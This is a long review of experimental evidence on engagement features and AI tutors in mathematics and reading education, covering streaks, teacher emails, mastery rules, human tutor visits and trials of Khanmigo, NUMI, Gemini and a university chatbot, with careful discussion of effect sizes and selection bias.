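With points and leaderboards, it also matters what the program rewards. If every completed exercise earns ten points, students can climb the leaderboard fastest by repeating easy ones. Game-like features can still help people learn. Michael Sailer and Lisa Homner (2020) combined earlier studies and found an average gain of 0.49 SD in learning outcomes, but the features ranged from points to stories, so this average is weak evidence about streaks. Michael Hanus and Jesse Fox (2015) compared two university classes over a semester and found lower motivation and exam scores in the one with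 badges and a leaderboard. They did not randomly assign individual students, so other differences between the classes may have contributed.

### When a streak breaks

Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch tested the effect of broken streaks in seven studies, published in 2023 as *On or Off Track*. Even when their actual past behaviour was the same, people were more likely to continue an activity if a log showed an unbroken streak than if it showed a broken one. The researchers concluded that keeping the streak had become a goal in itself.

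A broken streak made people less likely to carry on when they blamed themselves for it than when they blamed outside circumstances, and the effect was smaller when they could repair the streak. These studies measured whether people carried on, not how a broken streak affects learning, but they give a tutor's designers a reason to plan for the day after a missed session. The message "You lost your 36-day streak" presents 36 days of work as gone. "You've practised on 36 of the last 37 days" describes the same record and lets a student see that one missed day has hardly changed it.

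### Planning prompts in 247 online courses

Other interventions are meant to help students act on intentions they already have. A planning prompt asks a student to decide when and where to study, since a specific plan may be easier to follow than a general wish to keep up. In 2017, Michael Yeomans and Justin Reich reported that open-ended planning questions in a pre-course survey raised online course completion by 29% among students who said they intended to finish.

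Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, tested planning prompts and other short exercises in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford over two and a half years. *Digital Choice Architecture in Medical Education* reports that the study covered five interventions and 269,169 students. Kizilcec and colleagues expected medium to large effects like those in earlier studies, but the average effects across the courses were up to ten times smaller.

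Planning prompts and the other exercises meant to help students manage their own study increased activity in the first few weeks but did not raise the share of students who finished. The trial did not establish why the effect faded, but a plan made before the course may be out of date by the fifth week, for example if the student has a deadline at work.

A different exercise asked students to connect the course to their own values. It raised completion among students in developing countries, but only in courses where those students were otherwise less likely to finish than students elsewhere. Even with data from a quarter of a million students, Kizilcec and colleagues found little evidence that machine learning could predict which courses would have such a gap or choose which intervention to give each student.

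The trial's outcomes were course activity and completion. Completion requires more than logging in, but neither outcome tests what students know without help. A reminder can also look far more effective on some outcomes than on others. *Digital Choice Architecture in Medical Education* cites a 2023 study in which personalised reminders raised clicks on course resources from 415 to 778 in one group of courses. Clicks could rise this much without any change in completion, because clicking a link in a reminder takes a few seconds and finishing a course takes weeks.

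### Emails to teachers on Zearn

In schools, it may make more sense to remind the teacher, who decides when the class uses the program. *A national megastudy shows that email nudges to elementary school teachers boost...* (Duckworth, Ko and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Zearn Math, an online program used by about a quarter of US elementary school students. The study randomly assigned 140,461 teachers, with almost three million students, to a control group or to one of 15 sets of emails, sent weekly for four weeks in autumn 2021.

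The control group also received weekly emails, which reminded teachers that opening messages from Zearn earned them raffle tickets. The trial therefore compares more carefully designed emails with plain ones rather than with no emails.

Students in the control group completed an average of 1.78 lessons over the four weeks, or 178 per 100 students. The table gives the estimated change for some of the emails.

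| What the email did | Extra lessons per 100 students in four weeks |
|---|---|
| Asked the teacher to log in each week and check students' progress | 9.0 |
| Compared the class's progress this week with last week | 6.9 |
| Gave tips on teaching mathematics | 2.6 |
| Asked the teacher to plan the week's lessons, with a printable schedule | 2.5 |
| Asked the teacher to check which students were struggling | −1.1 |
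| Asked the teacher to plan the week's lessons, without the schedule | −1.5 |

Each estimate has a margin of error of about six lessons either way. After correction for testing 15 emails at once, only the first was clearly better than the control. Its gain of 5.06% is probably inflated, because the best of 15 results is usually partly due to luck. Duckworth and colleagues estimate a likely gain of 3.30%.

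Across all 15 emails, the average gain was 1.89%, or 0.01 SD. For a class of 21, that is less than one extra lesson in total over four weeks. The behavioural scientists who helped design the emails had predicted about one extra lesson per student, and Zearn's staff had predicted almost four. Errors this large are a reason for a company to test its reminders before relying on them.

Emails that referred or linked to data about the teacher's own students outperformed the others by 2.26%. This comparison is less secure than the main one because the researchers had not planned it in advance and the two sets of emails also differed in other ways. Still, "Your students completed 2.1 lessons last week" gives a teacher something to act on, unlike a general appeal.

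Duckworth and colleagues followed students for eight weeks after the emails stopped. Over that period, students whose teachers had received any of the 15 sets still completed about 2% more lessons than the control group. The researchers expect the difference to shrink over a longer period.

It is unclear how the most effective email worked. It asked teachers to log in but did not significantly increase logins. Students can use Zearn without their teacher logging in, so some teachers may have responded by giving the class more time on it. Students' minutes on Zearn rose in much the same pattern as lessons.

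The study's main outcome was the number of lessons completed, although its title refers to math achievement. Students must score 100% on a quiz at the end of each lesson to move on, so the count reflects some success with the material as well as time spent. The trial did not include a separate test, so other evidence is needed to determine whether extra lessons raise test scores.

Results like these have led some researchers to look beyond reminders. In a review of nudges in education, Oreopoulos, who also worked on the Zearn trial, concluded that messages to parents and programs that leave young people less choice, such as mandatory tutoring, look more promising.

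### Forecasts as a starting point for goals

A less forceful option is for the program to forecast how much a student is likely to practise next week, and for the student and a human tutor to choose the goal. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, the best model's forecasts were off by about eight minutes on average, for students who practised about 43 minutes a week.

They also tested a simpler rule, borrowed from programs that set daily step goals. It sets a person's target at the 60th percentile of their last nine results, slightly above the middle. If Leila's totals for the last nine weeks, from lowest to highest, were 20, 25, 30, 30, 35, 40, 40, 45 and 60 minutes, her next target would be about 39 minutes. Her targets will keep rising as long as she meets them.

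This rule's forecasts were consistently too high because students' practice time levelled off after the first weeks of the school year. Lessons take up a fixed part of the timetable, so students can't keep adding minutes the way a walker can add steps. If a tutor used the rule to set goals, students would often miss them.

Qiu and colleagues also asked eight college students who worked as online mathematics tutors to set goals for students using a dashboard. It showed each student's recent goals and results, sometimes with a recommended goal, and sometimes with a reason for the recommendation as well. One recommendation was to lower a student's goal, even though the student had just beaten the previous goal, because their practice had been inconsistent. The tutors gave most weight to recommendations that came with reasons, but generally wanted to make the final decision about the goal themselves.

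They also worried about how the program's reasons would sound to a child. One objected to the phrase "low learning rate," saying, "I don't think that's a good thing to show kids." A tutor can use the same information to suggest a smaller goal without labeling the student.

An accurate forecast can still be a bad goal. Suppose the model predicts that Leila's practice will fall from 40 minutes to 20. If she has a swimming competition that week, 20 minutes may be a sensible target. If she has stopped practising because she is stuck on unlike denominators, a lower target wouldn't solve the problem, and she may need a lesson with the tutor first. Both cases look the same in the log, but a tutor can ask her why she is practising less.

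Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work in which middle school students found it easier to set goals in minutes than in skills mastered. Goals in minutes are also easier to meet without learning anything, so Leila and her tutor might agree on two sessions of 15 minutes and also on solving one problem like 3/4 + 1/6 without a hint. Qiu and colleagues did not test how students respond to such goals or whether they learn more with them.

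## Unasked help and rules that require more practice

A reminder can get Leila to open the tutor, but if she gets stuck she still has to ask for help, and many students don't. Razzaq and Heffernan, in *Hints* (2010), cite a study in which students often did not ask for a hint after several errors. They cite another in which researchers classed 72% of the student actions they observed as unproductive help-seeking. Some students guess because it is quicker than reading a hint. Others may worry that the program will penalise them for asking.

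Other students ask for help but only want the answer, though they may know how to use a hint. Ido Roll and colleagues, quoted in LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle*, suggested that students may prefer a correct answer now to a larger benefit later. If so, teaching them how to ask for help won't change much while the quick answer remains as rewarding as before.

A tutor can respond by offering help before students ask, or by requiring several correct answers before they move on, so that copying one answer gains them little. In 2026, a large trial in Tennessee tested these approaches separately and together.

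### When to give help and when to wait

Suppose Leila adds 9/12 and 2/12 and again gets 11/24. A tutor that immediately explains why the twelfths stay the same takes away her chance to notice the mistake herself. Richard Burton and John Seely Brown warned in 1982 that when a computer coach tells a student something, it is "robbing him of the opportunity to discover it for himself". But a tutor that waits may leave her repeating the mistake for ten minutes. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven later named this the "assistance dilemma". The right choice depends on whether she could have found the mistake alone, which the tutor can only estimate.

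Razzaq and Heffernan assigned 72 eighth graders two algebra topics in ASSISTments, one with hints that appeared after every error and the other with hints only on request. Students took the same four-question test before and after each topic. Among the 61 who completed both parts, scores rose by about 14 percentage points with hints on request and 4 with automatic hints, a difference of 0.35 SD. Hints on request had a clear advantage among students who asked for many hints, while those who asked for few learned about as much either way.

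The experiment lasted one class period. The students were used to asking for hints, so the automatic ones may have confused them. The automatic hints also appeared after every error, even a typo, so the result is better evidence against interrupting students at every error than against unasked help in general.

Designers have also tried to discourage gaming directly. When they added delays between hints, students seemed to find new ways to game, according to *Baker - Closing the Loop*, a project page from the research centre LearnLab. Ryan Baker and colleagues instead built Scooter, an animated character that showed displeasure when the program detected gaming and gave the student extra exercises on the material they had bypassed (*Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System*, 2006). Students gamed less with Scooter. Those who received many extra exercises also learned considerably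 more than gaming students usually did, although they were not chosen at random.

The Help Tutor gave students feedback on how they sought help. *Help Helps, but only so Much* (Aleven, Roll and colleagues) reports that students became more deliberate in using hints, which is a change in behaviour but not yet a gain in learning. Systems that detect and respond to students gaming the system have usually been slow to build and hard to scale. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* (Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues) still describes effective interventions as scarce, and reports that adding game features did not consistently help students who game the system.

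### How NUMI steps in

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of unasked help from a language model in NUMI, a mathematics practice program built for the study. In March 2026, 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, used it for one class period. At login, the program randomly assigned each student to one of two topics, to a version with or without an AI tutor, and to either a mastery rule or free progress. Every version had videos, practice questions, immediate feedback and worked solutions, so the trial measured what the AI added to ordinary practice software.

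Students with the AI tutor could click "Help me get started" before trying a question. For 3/4 + 1/6, the tutor might tell a student that she can only add parts of the same size, then ask whether she should first (A) rewrite both fractions as twelfths or (B) add the top numbers. One option was correct and the other reflected a common misconception, so the student still had to think. The button then disappeared until she had tried two more questions.

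After a student's first wrong answer, the tutor gave help without being asked. It named the likely misconception and went through the solution, asking a question at each step. After later errors, it alternated between this walk-through and a review of the worked solution. Students without AI saw only the worked solution.

The prompts also specified how the tutor should reply to different kinds of message. Frustrated students got a supportive reply that steered them back to the problem, and during a walk-through they could also choose to skip it. Students who demanded the answer got a question instead. After three wrong answers in a row, the tutor was supposed to start with a warm or funny remark, like "a cool older sibling". The ban on giving answers applied only to the tutor's messages, and students could still open the worked solution from the practice page.

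The mastery rule was meant to make that shortcut less useful. Students had to watch at least a minute of the video and then answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, so reading one solution would not help much unless they could also solve the next problems. Students with free progress could move on much sooner.

A week later, 6,327 of the students took a four-question test in class, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on the other topic.

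### More correct runs without better retention

The table shows how the four groups did. The first two columns of figures cover the first of two exercises in the practice session.

| Version | Questions completed | Reached three in a row | Practised topic, a week later | Unpractised topic, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, free progress | 5.2 | 30% | 39% | 34% |
| No AI, mastery rule | 9.8 | 58% | 37% | 32% |
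| AI, free progress | 4.2 | 28% | 37% | 32% |
| AI, mastery rule | 6.9 | 57% | 39% | 33% |

Without AI, the mastery rule added 4.6 questions and raised the share of students who answered three in a row correctly by 29 percentage points, but it had almost no effect on what they retained. Practice helped a little: students with neither AI nor the rule averaged 0.11 more correct answers out of two on the practised topic than on the other one. The rule changed that gap by −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.06. A moderate benefit is still possible, but not one as large as the increase in correct runs.

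One explanation is that students who keep trying will eventually get a lucky run. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of getting each question right and learns nothing. The chance of getting at least three correct answers in a row is 25% in five questions and 51% in ten. That is close to the increase in the trial, where students went from about five questions to ten under the rule. Extra attempts alone could therefore produce an increase of that size, but this doesn't prove that luck caused it, because real students differ in ability and stop at different points.

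Students under the rule got only 1.2 of their 4.6 additional questions right, or 27%, compared with 43% for students with neither the rule nor AI. Their rate was lower partly because the rule keeps struggling students on the exercise while the others move on.

Other students may have understood the method during practice and forgotten it within a week. Practising similar questions without mixing in other types makes forgetting more likely. Some may have taken the test less seriously than the practice. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

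A stricter rule would reduce lucky runs, but at a high cost in time. If p is the chance of getting each question right, the average number of questions needed for a run of n correct answers is:

(1 − pⁿ) / (pⁿ × (1 − p))

A student with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly needs 14 questions on average to get three right in a row, and 62 to get five. With a 90% chance, the averages are about four and seven. Struggling students would therefore do most of the extra work, even if the questions weren't teaching them anything.

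Time was already short in the trial, and only 56% of students under the mastery rule attempted the second exercise, compared with 78% of those with free progress. Any benefit from more practice on the first exercise may have meant less practice on the second.

The result isn't evidence against mastery learning in general. Benjamin Bloom argued in 1968 that most students could reach a high standard if teaching let them master each unit before starting the next, and a 1990 review of such programs found gains on average. Three correct answers in one sitting is a much weaker standard than mastering a unit. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest varying the type of question, asking for a short explanation, or checking again after a delay. Leila's tutor, for example, could wait to count Monday's skill as learned until she solves one problem like 3/4 + 1/6 on Thursday, mixed in with other kinds of problems.

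### What the AI changed after a mistake

The AI tutor slowed students down but helped them recover from errors. Under the mastery rule, students' next attempt after a mistake was correct 40.2% of the time with AI and 31.7% without it. Students with AI also needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer, but took 8.2 minutes to do so instead of 5.3.

These figures measure performance with the tutor's help, since students could also use the starting hint on the next question. Oreopoulos and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the hint from that of the walk-through. After getting the first question wrong, students with AI did 4.3 points better on the second, but the hint could account for most of that. After getting the second wrong, they did 9.4 points better on the third, and at least 5.9 of those points remained after allowing for the hint under the most cautious assumption.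 The walk-through probably helped, though this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of randomized groups.

After their first mistake, students with AI recovered more slowly and were 5.3 percentage points less likely to go on to get three correct in a row, possibly because they had less time left. Even if a tutor makes each attempt more productive, students may still finish less by the end of the lesson.

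The test a week later gives only weak evidence that the extra time helped. Among students under the mastery rule, 40.2% of those with AI correctly answered the practised question from the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without it (p = 0.065). On the matching question from the unpractised topic, the figures were almost the same, at 34.1% with AI and 33.9% without. This pattern is consistent with the AI helping students learn the practised material. But the difference on the practised question is also compatible with no effect, and it was the largest of the differences on the four individual questions.

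Students with both the AI and the mastery rule averaged 0.784 correct answers out of two on the practised topic, almost the same as the 0.780 averaged by students with neither. Students with only the AI or only the rule scored slightly lower, though this could be chance. Oreopoulos and colleagues conclude that AI is more useful when students have a reason to persist, but the trial gives schools choosing software little reason to expect that this combination will beat plain practice software after a single lesson.

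The researchers also report a gain from AI on harder topics, where the share of correct answers rose from 44.0% to 49.9%, but none on easier ones. Students without AI did better on the test for the supposedly harder topics (44.0%) than for the easier ones (29.9%), so the difference in gains may have little to do with difficulty and may not mean that the tutor helped most when students were stuck.

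One lesson may have been too short for students to get used to the tutor, and a four-question test could easily miss a small gain. The program also ran slowly on some days, which would have hurt the AI version more because it required more exchanges. A trial over several weeks could show whether better recovery from mistakes adds up to a measurable learning gain, and whether students catch up on the material they didn't reach.

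### Short visits from human tutors

Some schools have a person step in while students work with software. *Brief but Impactful* studied this in mathematics lessons where 191 middle school students used the tutoring program MATHia and university students visited over Zoom as tutors. The tutors prioritized students who were idle or making little progress, and students could also raise a virtual hand.

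During visits, students completed 1.61 times as many correct steps per minute as at comparable moments without a visit. Their pace usually declined as the lesson went on, but after a visit it roughly levelled off. Late visits produced a larger immediate increase than early ones, perhaps because students were more tired or had more unresolved confusion by then.

What the tutors said seemed to matter. In the visits with the largest increases, tutors often broke the problem into concrete moves, such as subtracting 84 from both sides, and finished by telling the student what to do next. In the weakest visits, they often checked that the audio worked, named a method without explaining it, or said only "Excellent". But a tutor who dictates each move will also raise the number of completed steps, so these figures can't show whether the student could solve the next problem alone.

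The estimate also leaves out about a quarter of the tutors' conversations, because the student did nothing in the program within a minute. Some of these conversations were greetings or short explanations. The results were similar with a five-minute limit, which still left out about 15%. The estimate of 1.61 therefore describes visits in which students kept working and overstates what a tutor can expect from visits in general.

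The best length for a visit is less clear. Ten-minute visits raised the pace by an average of 41% while they lasted, and twenty-minute visits by 48%. The researchers see diminishing returns and suggest that several short visits may be a better use of limited time. But during the visits themselves, two ten-minute visits would add the equivalent of about 8 minutes of ordinary work, and one twenty-minute visit almost 10. The case for shorter visits is that they reach more students and that pace recovered faster after them than after long ones. The median visit was also not especially brief, at 14 minutes.

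### Which students gain from a visit

If tutors can't visit everyone, it makes sense to start with the students least likely to ask for help or manage without it. Gurung, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles Based on Student Needs*, studied such a policy at a US middle school. In the autumn, all students practised on the program IXL without human tutors. In spring, tutors joined by Zoom twice a week. They visited students who had scored below their grade's median on the previous year's state test, spending about 7.5 minutes with each per session. Students at or above the median got help only when they asked, usually for one to three minutes.

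The main analysis covered 287 students near the median. Compared with autumn, they spent 25% more time on IXL and became proficient in 36% more skills. Their growth on MAP, a standardized test, increased by about two points, or 0.1 to 0.2 SD. This is 61% of the growth expected nationally, but the percentage is large because students are expected to grow only three or four points from winter to spring.

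The study had no group without tutors in spring, so other changes between the seasons could have contributed. Across the full sample, average MAP scores rose 13 points from winter to spring in grade 5 but only 3 points in grades 6 and 7, about what national norms predict without tutors.

The evidence that weaker students gained more is suggestive. Near the median, MAP growth improved more for students whom tutors visited than for those who had to ask (p = 0.065), and the difference was clearer in the full sample. But the visited students also received more tutor time, and their growth had been slower in autumn, which left more room for a rebound. The estimated advantage was larger for students further below the median, but that pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.247).

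On IXL's own measure, however, students in the full sample who had to ask for help became proficient in about 2.6 more skills than students whom tutors visited.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers also found that weaker students gained more. Adding human tutors to software had no significant effect on state test scores overall, but students one standard deviation below the mean gained an extra 0.15 SD. In the NUMI trial, by contrast, the AI's estimated benefit on the delayed question was 3.0 points for students with above-median mathematics scores and 0.5 points for the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that an AI tutor's unasked help benefits struggling students as much as a person's might.

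Gurung and colleagues also cite a year-long randomized trial by Monica Bhatt and colleagues, with firmer evidence for combining people and software. Students worked with a human tutor one day and with software the next, and gained 0.23 SD on state tests compared with students who had neither. A separate trial of human tutoring without the alternating days had found a gain of 0.26 SD, at a higher cost. But students in the Bhatt trial had a tutor's sustained attention every other day, so the result can't show that a seven-minute visit would be enough.

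## Whether more use of a tutor brings more learning

Reminders, streaks and unrequested help are worth having if students who use a tutor more also learn more. Part of the case for them is simply that students can't learn from a tutor they never open. Suppose a program raises scores by 0.20 SD among students who use it as recommended, but only 5% of students do. If the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 0.01 SD, too small for a school to notice. Getting half the students to use it that way would raise the average to 0.10 SD without changing the teaching.

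The 5% is realistic. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a "five-percent problem" in education technology, a rule of thumb that only about one student in twenty uses a program as directed. But the calculation assumes that students who need persuading would gain as much as those who already use the program, and usage records can't show whether they would.

### Why heavy users score higher

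Studies of practice software often report results only for students who used it as recommended. The Isegoria blog post *Education technology is widely used, but growth in achievement has not followed* (2026) lists such effects for three mathematics programs: 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.22 for i-Ready. These figures can look impressive even when the software has no effect.

In a hypothetical example, 100 students in Leila's year get a tutor that has no effect on learning. Twenty are keen and will average 70 points on the final test. The other 80 will average 55. Sixteen students from each group use the tutor regularly.

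| Group | Keen students | Other students | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 16 | 16 | 62.5 |
| Everyone else | 4 | 64 | 55.9 |

Regular users score 6.6 points higher than everyone else, or 0.33 SD if the standard deviation is 20, although the tutor taught them nothing. The gap comes from selection bias, because half of the regular users are keen, compared with 6% of the rest.

Comparing students with the same earlier scores reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If two students both scored 55 last year, the one who has since decided to work harder will probably use the tutor more and also improve more.

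Random assignment avoids this bias. Suppose the tutor adds two points to each regular user's score, and the school gives it to 50 students chosen at random. If 32% of them use it regularly, those 50 will average about 0.64 points more than the other half of their year. Dividing 0.64 by 0.32 gives the correct gain of two points per regular user, whereas comparing users with non-users would give an estimate of 8.6.

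A study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor, has this weakness. About 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in 2025–26. According to Barshay, those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Motivation could explain the difference. The comparison could also understate a real benefit, because the program encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling students. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomized trial.

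Goblins does not appear to have solved the five-percent problem. Half the students reached two problems a week, but only 6% used it for at least half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for such software.

### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

Students in the Khanmigo trial had less choice about whether to practise. In its 18 middle schools, students who were behind in mathematics already had daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In the randomly chosen grades, they spent these sessions on Khan Academy exercises at their own level. They could open Khanmigo with one click, but it would not give answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

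Oreopoulos and Low found that students in the chosen grades practised for about 30 minutes a week on average, including those who had since left the sessions. Their scores rose by about 0.06 SD per school year across the two years. The gain was 0.08 SD in the second year but only 0.02 SD in the first, which could easily have been zero. The difference between the years could also be due to chance, so the trial supports a small gain but does not establish its size.

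Students practised regularly but rarely talked to the tutor. In the second year, 96% of the 563 students with detailed records sent Khanmigo at least one message. The median student messaged it on a third of practice days and in only 17% of exercise sessions that included a mistake.

Most of the messages contained little mathematics. About 15% included a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Clicks on suggested prompts made up 24%, and another 13% were minimal replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer. The largest group, 39%, was bare answers to Khanmigo's questions. These are hard to interpret, because a student who types "12" in reply to a question about a common denominator is responding as intended.

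In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages. The rollout was not randomized, but the result suggests that students weren't ignoring the tutor simply because they hadn't noticed it.

To assess whether the AI contributed to the gain, Oreopoulos and Low compared their results with a study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo by Taryn Eames and colleagues. That study estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. Students in the Tennessee trial practised for about 10.8 hours in the second year, so at these rates they would be expected to gain 0.05 to 0.09 SD. Their actual gain was 0.08 SD, so practice alone could account for it.

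This doesn't prove that Khanmigo added nothing. Eames and colleagues did not get their figures from a randomized trial, and they found smaller gains for weaker students, the group served by the Tennessee sessions. A direct test would need another group that used Khan Academy without AI.

Oreopoulos and Low also found that, among students who had Khanmigo, those who chatted more scored slightly higher. But the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of skills each student had mastered. Selection could affect this result too. And if chatting helps students master skills, accounting for those skills would hide the benefit.

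### Where the 0.14 SD figure comes from

Oreopoulos and Low also report an effect of 0.14 SD for a full year of "active participation". They count any student with a place in the remedial sessions as a participant, even one who never sent Khanmigo a message, so the figure is not the effect of actively using the AI tutor.

The figure comes from the second-year gain of 0.084 SD for everyone in the chosen grades. On average, those students had a place in the sessions for 61% of their terms, since many left when their scores improved. Dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives about 0.14 SD. This calculation assumes that students kept no benefit after leaving the sessions. If they kept some, 0.14 is too high. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.28 SD.

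Readers drew conflicting conclusions from the trial. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, founder Sal Khan chose 0.14 SD as the number to "anchor on". The web page for Oreopoulos and Low's paper lists a news article with a summary that describes "thin engagement and no learning gains". Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, reported that Khan Academy seemed to help but that the benefit didn't seem to come from the AI.

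Chalkbeat's reading fits the evidence best. The claim of "no learning gains" is wrong about the program as a whole, and the 0.14 SD figure doesn't isolate the effect of the AI tutor. A district deciding whether to use the program in its remedial sessions should expect a gain closer to 0.06 to 0.08 SD, because some of its students will also leave partway through. Even that could be worthwhile, since the licence costs about $15 per student per year.

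### Helpers for an AI reading tutor

If students won't talk to an AI tutor on their own, an adult or an older student might get them started. Robinson and colleagues tested this in two randomized trials with an AI reading tutor. One took place at after-school sites, with 174 children in grades 1 to 5 and program staff as helpers. The other took place during the school day, with 181 children in grades 1 to 3 and middle school students as helpers.

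The helpers met groups of two to five children, spent ten minutes checking in with them, supervised about fifteen minutes on the platform and finished with a short reflection. They did not teach reading. Children without a helper were supposed to use the platform for the full half hour, so the helpers had to make up for less scheduled time on the platform.

| Average per child | After-school trial | School-day trial |
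|---|---|---|
| Minutes a week without a helper | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes a week with a helper | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Stories a week without a helper | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Extra stories a week with a helper | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Extra minutes over the whole trial | 22 | 98 |

The number of stories children read rose by 71% in the after-school trial and by 80% in the other. These percentages sound large because children read so few stories to begin with. In the after-school trial, they went from about one story every three and a half weeks to one every two weeks. The provider says students typically begin to benefit at about 30 minutes a week, but even children with helpers averaged far less.

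Reading scores did not improve in either trial. The estimates were slightly negative but compatible with no effect. These results can't show whether more use would help, because the helpers increased use so little. If an hour of reading practice raised scores by 0.007 SD, as Oreopoulos and Low estimated for mathematics, 98 extra minutes would add about 0.01 SD, which a trial with 181 children could not detect.

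The SCALE Initiative's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* concludes more broadly that adding human oversight to AI tutors helps engagement but not achievement. The two reading trials provide much stronger evidence for the effect on engagement than for the lack of effect on achievement.

Among children without a helper, those who used the tutor tended to be stronger readers and were less likely to receive special education services. Helpers did not significantly raise the share of children who ever used the platform, so their effect came mainly from increasing use among children who would have tried it anyway.

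### A university tutor that few students opened

A trial at the University of Maryland seemed to show that merely offering a tutor can do harm, whereas the worst outcome so far has been that students didn't use the tutor and gained nothing. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in autumn 2025 (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would add an AI assistant to their course site. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected.

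Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant. Recorded participation on the course site, such as quizzes, assignments and discussion posts, was 0.90 SD lower. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gave only the 0.37 SD figure for grades.

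Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have reduced students' engagement with existing course activities. Students who used it were more likely than their classmates to report asking the instructor fewer questions. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were about practice and test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

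In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) objects that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant. About 40% of those students had just one session, and most courses had almost no use. Bartanen argues that such light use should have produced an effect close to zero, and that readers could reasonably dismiss the large negative effects.

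A rough calculation supports the objection. If the assistant affected only the 15% of students who opened it, an average drop of 0.29 SD across all students would require a drop of almost 2 SD among those who did. A drop that large would move a typical student from the middle of the class to about the 3rd percentile, in many cases after a single session.

The assistant could have affected other students indirectly if some instructors answered fewer questions or posted fewer activities because they expected it to help. Random assignment might also have given the assistant to stricter graders, or to instructors who made less use of the course site. With only 30 instructors, a few unusual ones could shift the averages considerably. None of these explanations would mean that talking to an AI tutor lowers a student's grade.

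The assistant also did little tutoring. By default it answered questions directly, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues limit their findings to the assistant as the university set it up.

Even allowing for the criticism, adding a chatbot to a course site did not get most students to use it and showed no sign of raising their grades. It remains unclear whether the chatbot did any harm, and if so, how much. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, who co-wrote the study, told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that it had no "clear findings". The university has put the wider rollout on hold.

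### Heavy use that replaced practice

The GPT-4 trial in Turkey by Bastani and colleagues is better evidence of harm, because its students did use the AI. Students with the ChatGPT-like tutor did better in practice than students without AI, but worse on the exam. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Hamsa Bastani explains that students ask for help too early and undermine their own "productive struggle".

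A usage log can make such students look engaged. It would show more activity for someone who pasted in ten problems and copied the answers than for a classmate who worked through five and asked for one hint.

Students who used the trial's protected tutor largely avoided the drop in exam scores. Both groups used the same model and worked on the same material, which suggests that the difference in their exam results came from the kind of help they got rather than from having a chatbot at all.

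GPT-4 is now an old model, so the size of the harm may be different with current tutors. But students can still copy answers from a better model, and those answers are more likely to be correct.

### Lessons that teachers built around Gemini

The most encouraging result comes from Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial in which teachers decided how students would use the AI. The trial included 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in a randomly chosen half of the classrooms built two of their four weekly lessons around Gemini's Guided Learning feature.

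Each of these lessons followed the same plan. The teacher introduced the topic, and students then worked in pairs on a shared device, with one typing while the other took notes and contributed ideas. Afterwards the class discussed what they had found, and the teacher summed up the main points. Teachers wrote the first prompts in advance so that students did not start with an empty chat window.

Students used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, and 69% reached the requested 12 hours. Only 5% of the conversation, by volume, was mainly about getting solutions. On a mathematics test that an outside firm developed and ran, students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 SD higher than the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the gain could be very small or almost twice the estimate.

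The effect differed greatly between grades, with an estimated gain of about 0.35 SD in grade 8 and a small loss of 0.08 SD in grade 7. Only 16 of the classrooms were in grade 7, so the loss may not recur elsewhere, but the trial gives no reason to expect a benefit in that grade. Students who started with stronger mathematics skills also gained more. The estimated gain was about 0.20 SD larger for each standard deviation a student started above the average.

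It is also unclear how much of the gain came from Gemini. The lessons combined the AI with pair work, planned questions and a class discussion, while the other classrooms kept their usual teaching. Each school also had a monitor who kept the devices charged and fixed technical problems. Giving the comparison classes the same lesson plan, with worksheets in place of Gemini, would help to separate the AI's effect from the effects of the other changes. Google & Fab AI describe the intervention as an integrated approach that depended on teachers, so a school that bought only the software should not expect the same result.

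Google & Fab AI write that students who used Guided Learning more benefited more, and put the gain at 0.016 SD per hour. That number is close to the overall gain divided by the average hours of use. The trial did not randomly assign classes to different hours of use, so it can't show whether later hours helped as much as the first. The hourly figure for Khanmigo has the same limitation.

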